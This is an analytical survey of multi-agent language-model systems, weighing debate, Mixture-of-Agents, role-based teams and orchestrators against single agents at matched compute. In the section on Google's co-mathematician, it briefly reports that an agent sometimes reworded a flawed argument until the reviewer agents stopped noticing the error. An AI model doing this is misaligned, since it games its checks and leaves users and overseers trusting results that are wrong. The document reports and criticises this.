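Agents can search in parallel, which saves time and keeps one agent's bad early guess from steering the whole search. Each agent has its own context window, so a team can read far more text than one model can take in at once, as long as each agent passes on only what matters. Agents can also have specialized roles. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) points out that one model can do many different things under different prompts, so a conversation between differently prompted copies can combine those abilities. A separate agent can also check a draft without having the writer's reasoning in its context.

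Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) also compares teams of models to human societies. It argues that individual people have become more intelligent over the last 100,000 years, but societies have become far more capable because people coordinate. The comparison is a bit generous, since people bring different knowledge to a society, while many of these teams are copies of one or two models.

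### Debate

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), several copies of one model answered the same question independently. The scaffold then pasted the other copies' answers into each copy's prompt, with an instruction to update its answer. It could repeat this step for any number of rounds.

In one of their problems, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The question is how many gems there are in total.

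1. Agent 1 set up the wrong equation, tried out some values and answered 225. Agent 2 worked out that there were 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, and gave the right answer, 595.
2. After reading agent 2's solution, agent 1 accepted the 140 rubies. But it wrongly subtracted 35 from the number of emeralds and answered 560. Agent 2 stayed with 595.
3. Agent 1 read agent 2's solution again and also answered 595.

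A vote on the first answers would have been a tie. In a debate, each agent receives the others' reasoning as well as their answers, so one agent's sound argument can lead the others to change their answers.

Debate can also lead to a correct answer that no agent had at the start. Du and colleagues had ChatGPT and Google's Bard discuss how long it takes to download a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute if a restart interrupts the download for 20 minutes at 40%, and it then has to start over from the beginning. ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes, because it counted only the remaining 60% after the restart. Bard answered 100, but its working included the fact that the full file takes 100 minutes. In the next round, ChatGPT added 40 minutes for the first attempt, 20 for the restart and 100 for the full download, and got the correct answer of 160.

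Most of the tests used three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds. In the table, "reflection" is self-critique by one agent, and the scores are percentages.

| Task | One agent | Reflection | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| School math problems | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 63.9 | 57.7 | – | 71.1 |
| Facts in biographies | 66.0 | 68.3 | – | 73.8 |
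| Valid chess moves | 29.3 | 38.8 | – | 45.2 |

Debate beat a single call, the easiest baseline, on every task. The vote is a harder test because it also uses several answers, but it had only three, and matching debate's compute would have taken roughly nine, as in the earlier example of a three-agent debate. Even with this advantage, debate led by only four questions out of 100 on the school problems, which could easily be chance. Its lead of almost 13 points in arithmetic is less likely to be chance.

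Du and colleagues left the vote out of the other three tests because the responses were hard to compare. That makes sense for biographies, but MMLU is multiple choice, so they could have used a vote there.

Only the test of ChatGPT and Bard compared a team with its best member. Of 20 school math problems, Bard solved 11, ChatGPT solved 14, and the two together solved 17. This result supports mixed teams, although a difference of three problems is weak evidence.

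Arithmetic scores rose as Du and colleagues added agents, and as they added rounds of debate, up to about four. The agents tended to agree too readily, and prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. Giving the agents different personas, such as a doctor and a mathematician, raised the MMLU score from 71.1 to 74.2. But the agents sometimes converged on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it.

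### Mixture-of-Agents

In a Mixture-of-Agents, models combine everyone's answers into a new one, whereas debaters revise their own. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, had noticed that a model tends to write a better response when it can read other models' responses first, even if those are worse than what it would have written alone.

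The system works in layers. Several models, called proposers, respond separately to the user's request. Every model in the next layer receives the request and all of these responses, along with an instruction to assess them critically and write a single better response. The last layer needs only one model, the aggregator, whose response goes to the user. In symbols,

yᵢ = ⊕[Aᵢ₁(xᵢ), …, Aᵢₙ(xᵢ)] + x₁, and xᵢ₊₁ = yᵢ,

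where x₁ is the user's request, Aᵢⱼ is model j in layer i, ⊕ puts the responses into the aggregation prompt, and + joins two texts. Each layer therefore gets the original request again, but it sees earlier layers only through the responses of the layer just before it.

The main system had six open models in three layers and made 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 calls per request. Wang and colleagues tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 typical user requests. A judge based on GPT-4 estimates how likely each response is to be better than one from an earlier version of GPT-4. The scores below are corrected for length because such judges tend to favor long responses.

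| System | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-110B, the aggregator, alone | 43.9 |
| WizardLM-8x22B, the strongest member, alone | 51.3 |
| GPT-4o alone | 57.5 |
| Two layers, with a smaller aggregator | 59.3 |
| Three layers | 65.1 |
| Three layers, with GPT-4o as the aggregator | 65.7 |

The three-layer system beat its best component by almost 14 points and also beat GPT-4o, a stronger model that was not part of it. However, the score measures a GPT-4 judge's preferences, which may differ from what is correct. On MT-Bench, which GPT-4 also grades, the team of open models scored 9.25 out of 10, slightly below GPT-4 Turbo's 9.31.

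The results were clearly better when Wang and colleagues had the aggregator write its own response than when they had it choose one of the six it was given. In one of their examples, a user wanted to talk about the song "Smooth". The response that Qwen, the aggregator, wrote by itself had a 35% chance of winning, and WizardLM's had 99%. The combined response drew on both, and on one from Llama 3. It also got 99%, a big improvement on Qwen's own attempt but only as good as the best response Qwen had read.

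In another experiment, with two layers and Qwen as the aggregator, the win rate was 47.8% with a single proposed response, 56.7% with six responses from Qwen, and 61.3% with one response from each of the six models. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from having more responses, and one third from having different models. The benefit of using different models is in doubt, however, because six responses from WizardLM alone led to a win rate of 63.8%, and *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) found that several outputs from one model worked better than a mix.

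Wang and colleagues compared prices, but they did not test one model with as many tokens as the team used. The two-layer system cost about as much as GPT-4o and scored 1.8 points higher. This was a fair comparison for someone choosing between the two products in May 2024. It is weaker evidence for the value of combining models, since a team of cheap open models and one commercial model differ in much more than structure. The user also has to wait for all the earlier layers to finish before the first word of the response appears.

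### Roles in a simulated software company

In debate and in a Mixture-of-Agents, every agent works on the whole question. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among agents by role, as a software company does. The product manager turns the user's request into a list of requirements. The architect uses the list to produce a design that specifies the files, data structures and interfaces, and the project manager splits the design into tasks. The engineer writes the code, and a quality assurance engineer writes tests for it.

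The agents exchange documents in a fixed format instead of chatting. Hong and colleagues compare free conversation to the game of telephone, in which a message gets more distorted each time someone repeats it. The agents put all documents in a shared pool. Each agent reads only the kinds its role needs and starts once they are ready. The engineer, for example, can read the original requirements instead of relying on another agent's summary. It also tests its code and can try to fix it up to three times.

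MetaGPT with GPT-4 scored 85.9% on the HumanEval programming problems and 87.7% on MBPP, against a baseline of a single call to a model. Running the code added 4.2 points on HumanEval and 5.4 on MBPP, but a single agent could have run its code too. The baseline is also uncertain, since single GPT-4 calls scored 86.5% on HumanEval in Kapoor and colleagues' test, slightly higher than MetaGPT's score.

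The benefits of an architect probably don't show on short problems, so Hong and colleagues also had MetaGPT build small programs such as games. They compared it with ChatDev, another team whose agents converse more freely. On a scale from 1 (does not work) to 4 (flawless), MetaGPT's programs averaged 3.75 and ChatDev's 2.25. MetaGPT's programs needed an average of 0.83 human corrections each, and ChatDev's needed 2.5. This is good evidence that teams work better when their agents exchange documents than when they converse, though it covers only seven tasks. The comparison also doesn't match any of the three baselines, because both systems are teams.

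One experiment compared the team with a single agent by removing roles. On two tasks, the engineer alone scored 1.0 and its code needed ten corrections. Adding a product manager, an architect and a project manager raised the score to 4.0 and reduced the corrections to 2.5, while the cost rose from $0.92 to $1.39. A 50% increase in cost seems small for the difference between a broken program and a working one. Still, two tasks can't support much of a conclusion, and the experiment didn't test whether spending the extra 47 cents on another attempt by the engineer alone would have helped as much.

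### An orchestrator with workers

AutoGen is a library from Microsoft for building teams in which the agents can be language models, tools or people. One of the systems that Wu and colleagues built with it answers questions about supply chains, such as what would happen if a coffee company stopped shipping from one supplier to one roastery. An agent called the Commander acts as the orchestrator:

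1. It sends the question to the Writer, which produces code to calculate the answer.
2. It sends the code to the Safeguard, which checks whether it is safe to run.
3. If the Safeguard approves, the Commander runs the code and asks the Writer to explain the result. If not, it returns the code to the Writer with the objection.

Wu and colleagues compared this arrangement with one agent that both wrote the code and checked its safety. On 100 tasks, half of them unsafe, separating the two roles raised the F1 score for detecting unsafe code by 35% with GPT-3.5 and by 8% with GPT-4. The single agent used the same model but did not have an equal budget. Since the stronger model gained much less, separate roles may partly make up for a model's difficulty in following two instructions at once, though this is a guess based on only two models.

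They also added a third agent to a two-agent system for the household game AlfWorld. When the system began to repeat a mistake, the new agent reminded it of a rule of the game, for instance that the player must pick up an object before examining it. This raised performance by 15% on average. AutoGPT had no such agent to break its loops. But some of the gain may come from the rules themselves, which a developer could also have put in the original prompt.

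### Anthropic's research system

In June 2025 Anthropic described the system behind the research feature of its assistant, Claude. A lead agent analyzes the user's question, plans an approach and saves the plan to memory, because it would otherwise lose the plan if its context grew past 200,000 tokens. It then starts subagents, typically three to five, and gives each a separate part of the question. The subagents search in parallel, evaluate what they find, refine their searches and report back. If the lead agent decides it needs more research, it can start more subagents. At the end, another agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

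The instructions to the subagents mattered. At first, the lead agent could assign tasks as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case, a subagent researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Early versions also started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions. Anthropic now has the lead agent specify a goal, an output format, suitable tools and clear limits for each task. The prompt also includes rules for how much effort to use. Finding a simple fact needs one agent and three to ten tool calls, while complex research may need more than ten agents.

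A team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One test question was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched one at a time and failed. Such questions suit a team well because the parts are independent and there is more to read than fits into one context.

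Anthropic tested its own product with its own evaluation. The company doesn't give the two scores behind the 90.2%, so the improvement could be from 10 to 19 or from 40 to 76. The baseline is a single agent running Opus 4, the team's stronger model, so this is roughly a comparison with the best component. However, the team and the single agent didn't use equal compute. Anthropic reports that its agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat and its teams about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent.

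Anthropic also examined why scores varied on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. The number of tokens used accounted for 80% of the variance in scores, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. Anthropic concludes that teams work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". This is a correlation from a different test than the one with the 90.2% gain, so it can't show how much of that gain came from tokens.

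Anthropic builds teams of models, yet it attributes their gains to extra computation, as critics of teams do. Anthropic argues, though, that a single agent can't make good use of so many tokens, because it works in sequence and its context fills up. Anthropic's data give the critics some support, because switching from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

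Anthropic considers teams a poor fit for work in which all agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, and in 2025 it put most programming in that category. Their cost also limits them to valuable tasks, but the speed can justify the expense, since running subagents and their tools in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. Anthropic's account persuaded Willison, who had been skeptical of teams because one carefully written prompt to a strong model usually produces useful work.

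### Google's AI co-mathematician

Mathematical research has the features that supporters of teams emphasize, since there are many possible approaches, most fail, and proofs need careful checking. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a team for this work that uses Google's Gemini models without special training.

A project coordinator discusses the problem with the user until they agree on a question and goals. It then starts workstreams, each with its own coordinator, which can call on further agents to search the literature, write code or attempt a proof. The agents share files, so one workstream can use a program that another has written, and failed attempts stay on record. Each workstream must produce a written report. Several reviewer agents check the report's logic, references and code, and the workstream's coordinator can't mark the work as complete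 until all of them approve. If it can't get their approval, it refers the problem to the project coordinator, and the user sees a warning.

The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system on an open problem in group theory. One workstream tried to prove the statement and another tried to disprove it. While reviewing a report, an agent noticed a method that might prove the statement, and the workstream switched to it. A reviewer then found a gap in the resulting proof. Lackenby saw how to fill the gap, and the system wrote up a complete proof. Other users had less success with the tool.

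Epoch AI tested the system on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of mathematics problems. A mathematician who wrote problems for the set describes them in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) as problems a professional would work on or give to an advanced postdoc. Epoch entered the problems itself, so Google's developers never saw them. The system solved 23 of 48 (48%), including three that no earlier system had solved. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that much of the team runs on, scored 19%.

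The baseline is the base model in Epoch's standard scaffold, which lets it run Python but limits its tokens. The team had no token limit, up to 48 hours per problem, and its own tools for searching the literature and running code. Zheng and colleagues credit the improvement to the parallel workstreams, the reviews and the tools, but we can't separate their effects from one another or from that of the extra compute in this comparison. The tools may well account for much of the improvement. In Google's own set of 100 research problems, the team solved one by reducing it to a logic puzzle for existing software, and another by looking up the exact statement of a theorem.

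The reviews do not guarantee a correct result either. When an agent couldn't fix an error in its argument, it sometimes revised the argument until the reviewers no longer noticed the error.

The technology outlet QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 in September 2026. That is about twice the team's score, but Epoch had replaced the problem set in the meantime. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) contains 43 problems, after an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some of the answers that counted against Google's team may have been right. Astra is also much newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its score is no evidence that one model does better than a team. Measuring what the team adds would require running Astra both alone and inside a system like Google's, on the same problems and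 with the same budget.

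## The case for one strong model, and the tests at equal compute

Google's team of mathematics agents beat a single model, but only the single model had a token limit. Critics of teams suspect that many reported gains depend on comparisons like this. They argue that a single agent keeps the whole history of a task in its context, while agents in a team lose part of it whenever they hand over work, and that a team's advantage comes mostly from using more tokens. Researchers have since tested these claims at roughly equal compute, with mixed results.

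### What a handover can lose

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, made the engineering case for using a single agent in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025), which Kim and colleagues cite among work that questions multi-agent teams. Cognition's main point is that an agent makes many small decisions without stating them. A second agent that sees only its own assignment will make different decisions, which may conflict with the first agent's.

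Suppose an orchestrator has one agent write a form that records the weight of parcels and another write the page that calculates postage. The first agent stores weights in grams, and the second assumes they are in kilograms. Each piece works when its agent tests it, but together they charge postage as if every parcel were a thousand times heavier than it is. A single agent would have had its choice of grams in context when it wrote the postage page.

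Longer messages can prevent such conflicts, but agents use tokens to write and read them. If the agents share everything, each one needs the same long context as a single agent, and the team loses the benefit of short, separate contexts.

Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* quotes the computer scientist Diyi Yang, who estimates that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work. She blames a lack of social intelligence, since the same agents code well alone. Her group finds that current models don't reliably report progress and check each other's work, as people on a software team do.

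A developer can also give one agent all of a team's roles. MetaGPT gave its architect and its engineer different prompts. A single agent could instead load an architect skill and then an engineer skill from a library of skills, the folders of instructions that SkillsBench tested. It would write the code with the architect's reasoning still in its context. However, nothing would run in parallel, and the whole job would have to fit into one context window. The agent would also have to pick the right skill, which probably gets harder as the library grows, just as picking a tool gets harder with a longer list. And if it reviews its own code, it may accept its own mistakes more readily than a separate critic would.

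### The data-processing argument

Tran and Kiela turn the point about handovers into a proof, using a theorem from information theory called the data processing inequality. It goes as follows:

1. Let Y be the correct answer and C the full context of a single agent, including its reasoning so far.
2. In a team, the agent that gives the final answer works from messages, M. The other agents produced M from C, so M = g(C), where g can include some randomness.
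3. M therefore depends on Y only through C. In that case, the theorem gives I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I(Y; C) is the amount by which knowing C reduces the uncertainty about Y.
4. An agent with C could write M for itself and then apply the team's own rule for getting from M to an answer. It would be right exactly as often as the team.
5. There may also be a better rule that uses parts of C missing from M. The lowest possible error rates therefore satisfy Pₑ(C) ≤ Pₑ(M).

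For example, suppose a document shows which of four equally likely suspects committed a theft. An agent that reads it can name the thief. If that agent tells a second agent only that the thief is one of the two gardeners, the second agent can only guess between them. The document contains two bits of information about the answer, and the message contains one.

The proof compares the best possible use of C with the best possible use of M, but real language models overlook relevant passages in long contexts and get distracted by irrelevant ones. Tran and Kiela represent this by replacing C with a degraded version, C̃. The theorem still ranks C above M, but it doesn't rank C̃ against M, so a model may do better with a good summary than with the full text.

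The theorem has two other gaps that matter for real teams. First, it doesn't account for the effort of working something out. The product of two large primes contains all the information about its factors, but a message that lists the factors can save a great deal of work. Second, the step M = g(C) assumes that the single agent has everything the team has, which is false if the team reads more text than fits into one context. The inequality also has no term for the budget, so it can't be used to tell whether a team uses a given budget well.

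### A test with matched reasoning budgets

Tran and Kiela tested two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the systems no tools and took questions from FRAMES and MuSiQue, using only the MuSiQue questions that require four linked facts. The budget covered reasoning tokens but not prompts or final answers. This slightly favors teams, because the messages that agents read from each other don't count toward the budget.

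The paper compares the single agent with five team designs. In the first, the sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps, and each worker passes its result to the next. The second team solves separate subtasks in parallel. The third uses roles such as solver and skeptic, and in the fourth, two agents debate. In the fifth, the ensemble, a judge picks one of several independent answers. The table gives the average percentage correct across the four models and both question sets.

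| Limit on reasoning tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

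The single agent has the highest average at every limit from 500 tokens up. It leads the best team by three points at 1,000 tokens and by almost nothing at 10,000. But the systems didn't have to use all the tokens they were allowed. With a limit of 10,000, Qwen3 on its own used 1,307 tokens per FRAMES question and scored 26.3%, while the team with roles used 4,850 and scored 27.1%. So the teams narrowed the gap at high limits while using many more tokens.

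The teams' lead at 100 tokens comes mostly from how Google's models handle the limit. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES, the sequential team scored 65.4% and the single agent 36.8%, but the team used 281 reasoning tokens on average and the single agent used 84. Google's documentation describes the limit as a guide, and a team makes several calls, each of which can exceed its share. Comparing only the requested budgets would make the difference of almost 29 points look like a gain at equal compute.

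Google's token counts are also hard to interpret. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, its count for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 1,687 reasoning tokens per MuSiQue question, but Tran and Kiela estimate that the visible reasoning came to only about 359. The visible text hardly grew once the limit passed 1,000. Tran and Kiela reasonably matched requested budgets, the only quantity they could control, so compute was only approximately equal for half of their models.

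A prompt can sometimes get a single agent to do the extra thinking that a team would add. Tran and Kiela told the single agent to list possible interpretations of the question and choose one before answering. With a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's MuSiQue score from 33.1% to 35.4%, but lowered Qwen3's from 26.0% to 23.1%.

Contrary to the overall pattern, debate beat the ordinary single agent at every limit on MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 1,000 tokens it scored 44.4% to the single agent's 41.3%, and by Google's count it used fewer tokens, 661 compared with 816. But its visible reasoning was about twice as long, so it's unclear which system used more compute. With the prompt for longer thinking, the single agent caught up at 2,000 tokens but not at 1,000. A single agent still looks like the better default for these questions.

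### Where the answers got lost

Tran and Kiela also looked for the information loss that their proof describes. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 1,175 MuSiQue questions both as a single agent and as a sequential team. Only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and only the team on 72. In 23 of the 124, the correct answer appeared somewhere in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer, which is consistent with information being lost in handovers. But the single agent also left out a correct answer from its own reasoning in nine of the 72, so this kind of loss can happen without a handover.

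The team's reasoning mentioned about twice as many people, places and other named things as the single agent's. This helped on some questions, where the single agent never considered the right answer, but on others the team drifted away from the question.

Tran and Kiela tested the effect of a degraded context by damaging part of Qwen3's reasoning before it answered. They compared the single agent with the sequential team on MuSiQue, with a limit of 1,000 tokens.

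| Damage to the reasoning text | Single agent | Sequential team |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 22.9 |
| 30% replaced with random tokens | 24.3 | 21.7 |
| 50% replaced with random tokens | 23.1 | 22.3 |
| 70% replaced with random tokens | 20.0 | 22.5 |
| 70% masked | 22.0 | 23.1 |
| 70% deleted | 22.9 | 21.5 |
| 30 irrelevant sentences added | 25.6 | 23.3 |

The team outperformed the single agent only when random tokens or masks replaced most of the text. This supports the claim that a team can win when a single agent can't use its context properly. In practice, an agent is more likely to face irrelevant text than random tokens, and the single agent stayed ahead with 30 irrelevant sentences. But far more text than that accumulates during a long research task, so the experiment can't rule out that a team would do better there.

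With no limit on reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the newest model in the study, scored practically the same on MuSiQue whether it worked alone (49.1%) or as a sequential team that split the question into steps (48.9%).

### A contrary result at equal running time

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, from a student workshop at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, reaches the opposite conclusion. It compares methods at equal estimated running time, which includes the calculations and the time needed to move the model's weights out of memory. A vote over ten answers from Llama 3.1 70B got 68.7% on a set of MMLU-Pro questions. On the same questions, a debate with four agents and two rounds got 70.0%, and a Mixture-of-Agents with five proposers and four layers got 71.4%.

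Every agent was a copy of the same model, so a mix of different models can't explain these gains. Voting stopped improving at around ten answers, while the Mixture-of-Agents was still improving at the largest size tested, plausibly because an aggregator can use the reasoning behind the answers, which a vote discards. Debate also stopped improving, at about four agents, perhaps because each extra round makes every agent's context longer, while an extra layer in a Mixture-of-Agents doesn't.

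The differences are small enough to warrant caution. Debate's lead over voting is 13 questions out of 1,000, or 1.3 points, and each score has a margin of error of about 2.8 points at this sample size. The 27-question lead of the Mixture-of-Agents is more convincing. But each figure is the best result from several configurations tested on the same questions, and a Mixture-of-Agents has more chances than a vote to score high by luck, because a developer can vary both the number of models and the number of layers.

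The choice of model may explain much of the disagreement with Tran and Kiela. Their models could use a larger budget by reasoning for longer before they answered. Llama 3.1 is an older model that was not trained to do this, so its single-agent baselines used the budget to generate several separate answers or to revise repeatedly, and revision lowered its score. A team may look better when the single agent has no good way to use the extra compute. The workshop paper also found that a larger model answering once could be more efficient than a smaller model with a lot of extra compute, which supports starting with the strongest model available.

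Hard questions benefited most from extra compute. On questions that Llama had less than a 25% chance of answering correctly, using 15 to 20 times the compute of a single answer raised accuracy from 8.4% to 17.4%, averaged over all the methods. On questions it could usually solve, accuracy rose from 94.4% to 96.6%. A team isn't worth the extra compute when a single model leaves little room for improvement, and a larger study has tried to find how well a single model must do before that happens.

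### What 260 configurations showed

In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared five architectures on tasks that need tools and many steps. Most of the detail below comes from their preprint, first released in December 2025. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave every architecture the same task prompts and tools. They tested nine models on four benchmarks and eight on another two, each in all five architectures, for a total of 260 configurations.

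The architectures are a single agent and four kinds of team. In the independent design, agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them. In the second design, an orchestrator directs three workers. In the decentralized design, three agents debate. The hybrid has an orchestrator but also lets the workers talk to one another. The independent design doesn't include a vote, so a bad score for it isn't evidence against self-consistency.

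The table gives average success rates in percent and leaves out the hybrid. The values marked "about" are calculated from rounded percentage changes in the preprint. The averages for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench include a ninth model, Gemini 3 Flash, which is excluded from the total of 260.

| Benchmark and type of task | Single agent | Orchestrator | Debate | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
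| Finance Agent, financial research | 34.9 | 63.1 | 60.9 | about 55 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, web research | 31.8 | 31.9 | 34.7 | about 21 |
| WorkBench, office tasks | 62.9 | 62.1 | 66.4 | about 56 |
| Terminal-Bench, command-line tasks | 34.4 | 27.8 | 32.2 | 35.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 52.2 | 50.6 | 49.4 | 44.4 |
| PlanCraft, crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8 | 28.2 | 33.2 | 17.0 |

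On average, the teams performed 0.3% worse than a single agent, but the results ranged from a gain of 80.8% on Finance Agent to a loss of 70.0% on PlanCraft.

Records of individual runs show why the two benchmarks differ so much. One PlanCraft task is to craft a diorite wall. A single agent took three turns to look up the recipe, move the diorite to the crafting grid and craft the wall. The orchestrated team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The recipe takes only one lookup, and every agent can already see the inventory, so only the third agent had useful work to do. The team used much of its budget on messages about this simple task.

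In a Finance Agent task about a merger, the single agent searched the news, then company filings, and then followed one lead at a time until its seventh turn, but its research was too narrow. In the team, one agent researched news and regulation, another the filings, and a third the merger's effects on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. These three subtasks hardly depend on each other. Kim and colleagues rate the two benchmarks as almost equally complex, 0.407 and 0.419 on a scale from 0 to 1, so how easily a task can be divided seems to matter more than how hard it is.

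The PlanCraft result may understate how well orchestrators work in general. A sensible orchestrator would have given the whole wall to one worker, and Anthropic wrote such a rule into the prompt for its research system. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't tune the prompts for each model. Their 28.2% figure shows how much a bad division of work can hurt performance, but a better prompt might have avoided some of the loss.

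### The threshold near 45%

Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression, an equation that predicts a system's success rate from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents and other measurements. The part that produces their best-known result is

0.040N − 0.236PN,

where N is the number of agents on a logarithmic scale and P is the success rate of a single agent on the same benchmark. Both are in standard deviations from their averages. Adding agents raises the prediction when P is low and lowers it when P is high. The two terms cancel at P = 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%.

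The reasoning behind the threshold is that when one agent already solves most of its tasks, a team has few failures to correct. The team's messages still use compute, and the team can still spoil work that was going well. Blind self-revision had the same problem.

The exact threshold is uncertain because the estimate of 0.040 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so it could easily be zero. If the other coefficient stays fixed, the threshold ranges across that interval from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The conversion to 45% also looks slightly off, because a positive P means a success rate above the single-agent average of 46.6%.

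The 260 configurations also come from only six benchmarks, so results from the same benchmark aren't fully independent. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the p-value of the 0.236 term rose from 0.004 to 0.105, and the term was no longer significant. They still call saturation their most robust finding, because the term for single-agent success by itself remained significant. But that term is positive, and shows only that systems do better on tasks that a single agent also does well. The claim that agents become less useful as P rises depends on the 0.236 term.

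As a separate check, they applied the threshold to SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. It was right for 15 of the 16 pairs of model and benchmark (94%). The published scores reproduce this figure if a team counts as helpful whenever the best of the four teams beats the single agent. That makes gains easy to find, because the highest of four noisy scores will often beat a single score by luck. Each score comes from only 20 tasks and typically has a confidence interval of about 20 points either way. Three of the gains that the threshold correctly predicted amount to one extra task each.

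If a gain is instead counted only when the four teams' average score beats the single agent's, the rule is right in 13 of the 16 cases. All three errors are pairs below 45%, where the rule predicts a gain but the teams' average was lower. In all seven pairs at or above 45%, the teams' average was below the single agent's score. Chance may explain part of this too, since a lucky high score for the single agent makes the teams look worse by comparison. Still, the threshold seems more useful as a warning against adding agents to a system that already works than as a reason to add them to a failing one.

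Kim and colleagues are suitably modest about the threshold in the journal version. They describe it as a practical rule for choosing an architecture and explicitly not as a universal principle, whereas the preprint presents its equation as a "scaling principle".

### Were the budgets really equal?

Kim and colleagues report that they matched the systems' budgets, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. Other figures in the preprint are hard to reconcile with this. A single agent could take at most ten steps, while an orchestrated team could take up to 45, with three workers each taking three steps per round for up to five rounds. Single agents averaged 7.2 turns and orchestrated teams 27.7. Their overall success rates were almost the same, at 46.6% and 46.3%, but single agents had about three times as many successes per token, so the teams must have used about three times as many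 tokens.

The results on PlanCraft and SWE-bench Verified are still good evidence for the single agent, because the teams lost despite apparently having a larger budget. The gain on Finance Agent is less certain. A single agent allowed 45 steps might also have covered the filings and the effects on operations, but more slowly. It would need to make up 28 points, so part of the team's advantage may well remain, but we can't tell from the study how much.

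Larger teams add to the cost quickly. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns, T, to the number of agents, n, and got

T = 2.72(n + 0.5)^1.724.

Since the exponent is greater than 1, doubling the number of agents more than doubles the turns. The formula predicts about 157 turns for ten agents. This extrapolates well beyond the small teams used to fit the formula, but it shows why a fixed budget leaves each agent in a large team with little room to reason.

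### How well the equation predicts

Kim and colleagues tested their equation on configurations they had left out when fitting it, and measured R², the share of the variation in the results that the equation explains. The full equation, with 20 parameters, had an R² of 0.373. A version with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents had 0.360. The full equation's R² varied by about 0.17 from one part of the data to another, so a difference of 0.013 is negligible. The full equation also came last of the four versions they tried on AIC, a score that penalizes extra parameters. Detailed measurements of how agents communicate apparently do little to help predict whether they succeed.

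The equation is better at ranking architectures. It correctly predicted the best one for 87% of the configurations left out of the fit, compared with 54% for a version based only on the model's ability. But these configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the rest, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the equation doesn't predict success rates well on a new kind of task. A developer with a different kind of work would still have to test both a team and a single agent.

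The preprint's figures for error amplification are 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for debate, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for an orchestrated team. They estimate, from the tokens in the records, how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how much more often the agents fail. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. Orchestrated teams failed almost exactly as often as single agents. An orchestrator that checks results before merging them would plausibly contain errors better than a system that just joins them together, but the difference in finished tasks is far smaller than the gap between 17.2 and 4.4.

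### Stronger models since then

The study includes no models released after 2025. After fitting the equation, Kim and colleagues tested three models that were new at the time on 100 web research tasks from BrowseComp-Plus.

| Model | Single agent | Orchestrator | Debate | Hybrid | Equation's prediction for the hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45 | 48 | 48 | 39 | 56 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36 | 44 | 50 | 44 | 56 |
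| Gemini 3 Flash | 34 | 48 | 40 | 40 | 56 |

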